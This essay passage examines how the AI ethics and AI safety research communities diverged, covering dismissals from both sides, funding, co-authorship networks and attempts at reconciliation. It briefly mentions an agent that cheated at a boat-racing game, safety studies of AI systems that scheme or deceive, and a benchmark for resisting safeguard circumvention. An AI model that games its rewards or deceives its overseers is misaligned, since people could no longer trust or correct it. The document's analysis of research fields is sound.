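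The use of a language model adds more doubt. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they agree completely. It was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores where they found those reasons persuasive, so the later figures are not an independent test. They checked only 100 of the papers that the model had called disengaged. Even if the model was right about all 100, it could still have been wrong about as many as 3% of the rest, or around 100 papers, which is a large number compared with the 163 in the other three modes.

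The rate of disengagement would still be high even with errors of that size. The comparison between confrontation and bridging is less certain, because reclassifying a dozen papers would change it noticeably.

### Dismissal and its rivals

None of these studies can show that the dismissals caused the pattern. The papers begin in 2018, two years after Crawford's essay, so they can't show what researchers studied before it. The available evidence from before 2018 suggests that the dismissals were not the cause, because the organisers of the first FAT/ML workshop were already concentrating on biased classifiers eighteen months before Crawford called superintelligence a distraction. Concern for people AI was already hurting could have produced both the research agenda and the irritation with Bostrom.

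Most other AI researchers also ignored advanced AI. Silva counted only 34 papers on the safety of highly capable systems among the 6,946 that the conferences accepted in 2020, or 0.5%. The great majority of researchers at these conferences had no stake in the distraction argument. Researchers of every kind changed subjects once there was something new to study. The number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, by which time they slightly outnumbered ethics papers. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) similarly finds that the leading subjects at five AI conferences changed abruptly after 2022.

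The work that ethics researchers supposedly left to others was rare even among safety papers. Silva found that, of 2,182 papers, 11 were mainly about tests for dangerous capabilities, 14 about AI systems that scheme or deceive, and 2 about controlling systems that might be hostile. The true total is larger, because much of this work happens at companies and evaluation groups such as METR, which often publish outside conferences. But an ethics researcher who had never tested a model for dangerous abilities was like almost everyone else who published at these conferences.

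Several ordinary pressures, including her training, could have kept her there. In a survey, Bo and colleagues found that researchers' choice of methods depends heavily on what they already know how to do, and that mentors and institutions push them towards familiar approaches. Money, time and access to participants also mattered. The survey covered methods, not topics, and came a decade after the first dismissals, but the same pressures probably affect the choice of topic too.

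Convenience clearly influenced what ethics researchers studied. Laufer and colleagues found 75 FAccT papers that used ready-made data. Of these, 14 used a public table of adults' incomes, 13 used COMPAS and 8 used a set of German credit records. Anyone could download these datasets, but people outside a company couldn't look inside its best language model.

American discrimination law gave researchers another reason to study bias. It protects particular groups, so a court or regulator may ask whether a system's error rates differ by race or sex, whereas no court in 2017 was asking whether a machine would resist being switched off.

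Access can't fully explain what ethics researchers studied, however. In 2016 OpenAI's researchers watched a program cheat at a boat-racing game, and such experiments were cheap. A computer scientist at FAT* who wanted to study badly behaved agents could have run similar ones. Anyone who dismissed the whole subject as a rich man's fantasy had one more reason not to study it.

The case that the early dismissals had some influence on research is stronger after 2020. General-purpose models existed by then, and a researcher who accepted Raji and Bender's criticism of general benchmarks had little reason to spend two years building one. A student who read Birhane and colleagues would also have noticed that hypothetical questions were out of favour. But work on anticipated harms could still be published, since FAccT accepted the 2023 paper by Chan and his colleagues on such harms from increasingly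 agentic systems.

AIES offers a rough comparison, since its organisers invited papers on human-level AI from the start. If hostility to the subject kept FAccT papers focused on deployed systems, AIES should have stayed different. Instead, the share of concrete papers at AIES rose unevenly from 38% in 2018 to 64% in 2021, when FAccT's share was 54%. This could mean that the hostility had spread from FAccT to AIES, or simply that there were more deployed systems to write about.

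Better evidence is possible, because the explanations predict different things.

| If the main cause was | Researchers should find that |
|---|---|
| Dismissal of general AI | Sceptics took up capability testing later than colleagues with the same skills and funding, and reviewers rejected such papers as hype |
| Training | Engineers moved first, whatever they thought about AGI |
| Access to models | Sceptics and believers moved together, as soon as they could use the models |
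| Funding | Topics changed after the grants did |
| Legal questions | Topics differed between countries with different laws |

FAccT's rejected submissions and their reviews would be particularly useful evidence. Interviews about projects that researchers considered and dropped would also help, although a researcher asked in 2026 why she ignored agents in 2017 may remember her reasons as better than they were. Nobody appears to have studied the rejected submissions or conducted such interviews.

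For now, the most likely answer is that the dismissals made little difference to the agenda before 2020 and somewhat more afterwards. Silva found that the mix of subjects in ethics papers stayed stable from 2020 to 2025, with fairness and discrimination accounting for 42% overall. That stability is weak evidence that the dismissals shaped research, even though chatbots were available to everyone by 2025. Researchers could have switched to studying chatbots without changing the mix, because a paper on stereotypes in a chatbot counts as fairness just as a paper on COMPAS does.

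### What safety researchers took over

Documentation practices spread well beyond the people who invented them. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,000 model cards and found that having one moderately increased a model's downloads. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) adopts the existing datasheet and concludes that only a few questions about security need adding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations refuse any training data that comes without a datasheet.

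The tools have changed in the process. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) proposes reframing the model card's section on ethical considerations around trustworthiness and risk management. Company lawyers may then be more willing to fill it in, but "risk" can as easily mean risk to the company as risk to a job applicant.

Researchers have supported audits more often than they have used them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 38 papers from the safety side and 21 from the ethics side as critical bridging. Of these, 13 safety papers and only 1 ethics paper dealt with giving public overseers the knowledge and power to check companies, for instance through reporting standards that the audited firms don't control. But Silva found that just 0.4% of safety papers used evidence from an audit, compared with 4.9% of ethics papers.

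Similar methods don't always have a common source. Safety researchers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, but engineers were writing those for railways and nuclear plants long before FAccT existed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields' language has grown more alike, mostly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. They add that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound the same.

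The ethics practice that safety researchers have adopted least is reporting results separately for different groups. In Silva's collection, 11% of safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Some of this gap comes from Silva's definitions, which usually count work on social bias as ethics. But the omission matters in practice, because several papers from the ethics side have found that filters and training meant to make language models less toxic do more harm to speakers of African American English than to others. A developer who reports only how much toxic text a filter blocks will miss this harm. Filling in a model card as Mitchell and colleagues intended would require the developer to check for it.

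## How did relations with AI safety researchers develop?

Ethics and safety researchers rarely worked together, and some of them openly disliked each other. Ethics researchers called general AI a distraction, and at least one leading safety thinker said much the same about ethics.

### Dismissal from both sides

In the late 2010s, a Cornell computer scientist wrote on social media that people in AI had begun to think seriously about bad outcomes, and mentioned a Cornell course on AI's social and ethical challenges. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that he expected the net effect of "ethical" discussion to be negative. He thought it would be a "cheap, easy, attention-grabbing distraction" from the technical work that would decide the outcome. He added that the ethics of building a bridge amount to not having it fall down and kill people, and that the hard part is knowing how to prevent that.

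According to the blog post *Yudkowsky on AGI ethics*, Yudkowsky wanted the first AGI to do as little as possible. A suitable task might be to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, without strange side effects. He thought that if developers needed a complete theory of morality before their machine could do that safely, they had chosen the wrong design. A commenter pointed out that he was objecting to philosophy about the values of a future AGI, not to audits of bail software. But the same commenter complained that people would dismiss existential risk and then offer to work on a narrow ethical issue, as if that were a compromise.

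Yudkowsky's forecast has the same weakness as Crawford's 2016 complaint, since he gave no evidence that ethical discussion took time from technical work. He also assumed in his comparison that everybody wants the bridge. Someone whose house is in the way has an ethical objection that sound engineering doesn't resolve.

In May 2023, a CNN interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton about Gebru's criticism of language models. He replied that her concerns were "rather different" from his and not "as existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over, according to an opinion piece in West Hawaii Today (2023). He also said it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. Even if true, the remark was tactless, because Google had pushed Gebru out while she was voicing hers.

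Hinton ranked the harms without saying how likely each was. On severity alone, his ranking is hard to dispute, because a machine that replaced humanity would be worse than one that insulted some people. His critics also objected to his silence at Google. Margaret Mitchell told Fortune (2023) that she was upset he had not spoken out during his years of influence there, especially after Gebru's removal. Hinton answered in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) that he had never dealt with Gebru at Google, and had kept quiet because colleagues he trusted disagreed about her case. He still thought superhuman AI was the more serious threat, but said that people needed to confront bias and discrimination "urgently".

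Ethics researchers often attacked safety researchers' motives. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's ethics team, told Rolling Stone India that people who feared extinction tended to be rich, white or male enough to escape structural inequality, so they looked for other things to fear. Bender wrote in 2023 that elites were "unlikely to experience harm" from AI unless everyone else did first. This repeated Crawford's argument about affluent white men and has the same weakness.

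Gebru criticized effective altruism and its donors, and in a 2022 Wired article she accused the movement of pushing a dangerous kind of "AI safety". Other critics objected that the movement had used its money to place sympathetic advisers in Washington. This is a better complaint than the one about wealth and race, because a donor who pays for a legislator's advisers can influence policy whether sincere or not.

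### Jobs, money and credit

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), which Luke Thorburn of King's College London co-wrote, lists the grievances on both sides. Thorburn and his co-authors withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers can't check every insult it lists.

Ethics researchers had lost jobs at Google, which removed Gebru and Mitchell, and at Twitter, which eliminated Chowdhury's team after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. Some companies that had fired ethics researchers later invested heavily in alignment, and ethics researchers found this particularly galling. Safety researchers had a similar but milder grievance. One described a taboo under which anyone who raised the risk of uncontrollable AI would "be mocked and treated like a crazy person" and have trouble finding work.

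The complaint about money is easier to check. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for AI that could transform society. DAIR started with $3.7 million, but it is a single institute. In 2023, ten foundations pledged over $200 million for work on present harms, about the same as Coefficient Giving's total. However, the pledged money may not all have been paid, and these figures leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Some safety researchers deny that there is any imbalance.

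Another complaint was about credit. In an interview with Fast Company Middle East, Meredith Whittaker said that women, particularly Black women and other women of colour, had been the first to raise specific concerns about AI. She said people ignored them, then believed Hinton because they were "hearing it from the father". She was right about who got the attention, but Hinton could hardly have credited Gebru with his main warning, since Gebru thinks that warning is wrong.

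Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when the two fields work apart, researchers in one may "rediscover" the other's ideas without citing them. Transformer gives an example from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. Language researchers complained that newcomers from AI safety reinvented existing methods because they paid too little attention to academic conferences. These critics came from language research in general, so their complaint is only indirect evidence that safety researchers failed to credit ethics researchers.

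Even ordinary conversations between the two groups could go badly. Thorburn and his co-authors had heard of safety researchers who went to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the risk of rogue AI. Such bluntness may be normal among safety researchers, but the ethics researchers felt interrogated.

### A field with its own institutions

Safety researchers could question one another bluntly because they had built their own places to do so. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues described these places in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They studied four activities, which Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, lists as forecasting, research, prize competitions, and community-building through career advice and web forums. They argued that these activities reinforce one another and hold together an "epistemic community", whose members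 share values and ways of producing knowledge.

A student might read *Superintelligence* with a campus group, get career advice from an organisation that considers AI the world's most pressing problem, and post her first paper on a forum. She might then win a prize for it and apply for a grant from someone who reads the same forum. At each step, people who already share her main assumptions judge her work.

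*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) concludes from the study that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and a fairly small group has a lot of influence on policy. It proposes that safety researchers publish their materials and document their tests so that outsiders can challenge their claims.

Universities were partly responsible for this separation. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that until recently most academics thought of alignment as "very fringe". The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Safety researchers also wanted to work faster than academic publishing allowed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, said that even the quickest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like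 three years elsewhere.

There are good reasons to post work online first, but they don't justify avoiding critics. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at machine-learning conferences. Some said they didn't know how to write such papers or were too busy. Others said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. This is the worst of the three reasons, because researchers who talk only to colleagues are unlikely to discover a mistake they all make.

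Ahmed's study helps explain how beliefs spread among safety researchers, but it can't show that the beliefs are false. Ahmed had worked with the AI Now Institute, a critic of the AGI companies, although that doesn't make her description wrong. Ethics researchers also have their own conferences, favoured foundations and shared assumptions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that nobody has studied the ethics community in the same way, so we can't tell which community is more insular.

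### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to measure the separation between the two fields. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including FAccT, AIES and the main meetings on machine learning and language. They searched these for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then removed irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

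They scored each paper by the share of its matched safety and ethics terms that were safety terms, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scored 0.75. They labelled papers that scored 1 "pure safety" (2,874 papers), those that scored 0 "pure ethics" (2,959) and the rest "mixed" (609). They scored authors in the same way, using all of each author's papers, and drew a network of the 4,564 who had at least two papers.

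In that network, 83.1% of the links between co-authors stayed within one field. For example, in a hypothetical network of six researchers, Ana, Ben and Chloe work on safety, and each pair has written a paper together. Dev, Emma and Farid work on ethics, and Emma has written one paper with Dev and another with Farid. Chloe and Dev have also written a paper together. Five of the six links join people in the same field, so the figure for this network is 5/6, or 83%. Every path from one field to the other goes through Chloe and Dev, so the two fields would lose contact if either of them left research.

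The real figure is less striking than it looks. Roytburg and Miller describe it as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on one subject, but this can't be right. Under their definitions, someone with only safety papers can never share a paper with someone who has only ethics papers, because that paper would count as both. The links between the fields must therefore involve people who have published on both subjects. They made up 51% of the network, and the calculation apparently assigned each of them to one side or the other.

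The measure is also partly circular. A paper that two people wrote together counts towards both of their labels, which makes co-authors more likely to get the same label. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this doesn't correct for the circularity.

They also report that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, though their detailed results give this figure for authors, not papers. The table compares this figure and two other results with what they found after shuffling the labels.

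| Measure | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest safety–ethics paths that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest safety–ethics paths that run through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five links of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The first two rows show that a few people would account for most of the connections even if the labels meant nothing, because some researchers have far more co-authors than others. The third row is better evidence of a divide, but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were within five links of each other. An ethics researcher picked at random was slightly more likely to be that close to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.

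Keywords are a crude way to label papers. "Explainability" was on the safety list, so a paper on explaining loan refusals to customers could count partly as safety. On 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, keyword matching identified 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but its false positive rates were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model removed many irrelevant papers afterwards, but the final labels still came from the keywords.

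Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears. Including them might make the fields look further apart, because many safety groups publish only there, or closer together, because some joint work appears there. Researchers can also read and use each other's papers without writing one together. The two fields are probably somewhat separate, but the figure of 83.1% is more precise than the evidence supports.

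### Attempts at repair

Some researchers tried to connect the fields before the quarrels of 2023. In 2020 Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe re-examined *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that had turned philosophical worries about AI into a technical agenda. The paper set out five problems: harmful side effects, systems that earn rewards without doing the intended job, supervision of systems too complex to check fully, safe exploration, and conditions that differ from the training data. Raji and Dobbe compared these problems with real accidents. They found that the problems covered a range of failures, but that a fuller explanation also had to include the people and institutions around a system.

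A safety researcher might explain the sepsis program's failure in real hospitals by saying that the patients differed from the training data. An ethics researcher would also want to know why hospitals bought the program without testing it, and whether nurses could overrule it. Both are right, and a hospital needs both answers to prevent the next failure. Raji and Dobbe's paper showed that safety researchers' terms were useful for studying present harms, but it didn't end the hostility. Three years later, Raji herself complained of a "sci-fi narrative".

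In a July 2023 *Science* editorial, *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson accepted safety as a goal but argued that technologists alone should not decide which risks count or whose values AI should follow. They called for a sociotechnical approach. Stanford hosted a workshop on sociotechnical AI safety the same year. The term became popular, but its meaning remained vague. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left sociotechnical safety work out of their 2026 comparison because they found it unclear how it differed from existing safety research.

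Thorburn and his co-authors wanted people to stop thinking in terms of two camps. They thought the main real disagreement was about how likely AI was to escape human control, and that people's views on other questions often fit neither stereotype. They also mentioned informal meetings between the two groups at FAccT and at a safety workshop in 2023. Some ethics researchers were willing to cooperate, but only if safety researchers admitted that talk of extinction benefits AI companies, whether or not the danger is real.

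In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, a 2024 AIES paper, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas suggested practical remedies. Researchers should test disputed claims where they can, and say so publicly when they agree with the other side. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on distraction are an example of the first, and Narayanan's admission that he had been wrong about distraction is an example of the second, though there is no sign that the paper prompted either. The paper also suggested giving different concerns to different teams within one institution. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are wary of such neat divisions of labour, which may leave no one responsible for problems that involve both fields.

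The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) gave the two fields a shared conference, which is more than most earlier efforts did. Roytburg and Miller presented their study at its second meeting, in 2026. They praised the association but noted that even its call for papers put safety and ethics into separate tracks, so the two groups did not always meet in the same sessions.

Researchers from both fields also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led. Roytburg and Miller list Raji, Narayanan, Kapoor, Nelson and Nuria Oliver among its authors, along with Hinton and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI. The report reviewed evidence, so contributors didn't have to agree on a list of demands, and some probably advised more than they wrote. Roytburg and Miller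 complain that it largely neglected bias and fairness, which is a little harsh, since it had a section on bias.

Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Whittaker are not on the list. They may have refused, or nobody may have asked them. In a 2023 essay, *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*, Bender had denied that the two groups were ever one community.

Some ethics researchers were happier to work on "safety" with industry than with people who feared extinction. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), published in June 2025, contains the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety. Its authors include Raji, Kapoor and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, as well as staff from Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral. None listed an affiliation with an organisation devoted mainly to existential risk.

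### The case against merging

Some people would go beyond cooperation and treat the two fields as one. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. Under this definition, *Gender Shades* and a study of how to switch off a superintelligent machine would both be safety research. An advantage is that a funder would have to compare the two on their merits rather than reject one for its label.

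But the fields don't always have the same aims. Safety researchers mostly want to stop AI systems from failing. Many ethics researchers also want to know who is accountable for a system and whether anyone should have built it. Even if a bank's program predicts defaults perfectly, people denied loans are still owed an explanation and a chance to appeal. If all the work in both fields were called "safety", such questions might seem like side issues.

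Another worry is independence. Raji wanted accountability to come from outside the companies, whereas many safety researchers work inside them. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A merged field would probably depend more on AI companies and on the few large donors who support AI safety. But some safety researchers share this worry, and set up non-profit groups such as Redwood Research to escape commercial pressure. Concern for independence is therefore more a reason to keep a distance from companies than from safety researchers.

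Disagreement can also be useful. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour cooperation on shared problems, concede that confrontation can expose hidden assumptions, and that compromise sometimes lets companies look responsible without changing much. They also accept that the two fields may sometimes recommend incompatible policies. For example, if a company is deciding whether to publish a powerful model's parameters, an ethics researcher may want them public so that outsiders can look for bias, while a safety researcher may want them secret so that criminals can't remove the safeguards. A joint committee might settle on a vague sentence about responsible openness, but a legislator would learn more from hearing each researcher make the case and answer the other's objections.

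Ethics and safety researchers can still share tools without merging their fields or agreeing about the risk of human extinction. Roytburg and Miller propose a benchmark that would require a model to resist attempts to get around its safeguards while treating different groups fairly. Such a test could catch a filter that blocks dangerous requests but also blocks harmless messages in African American English.
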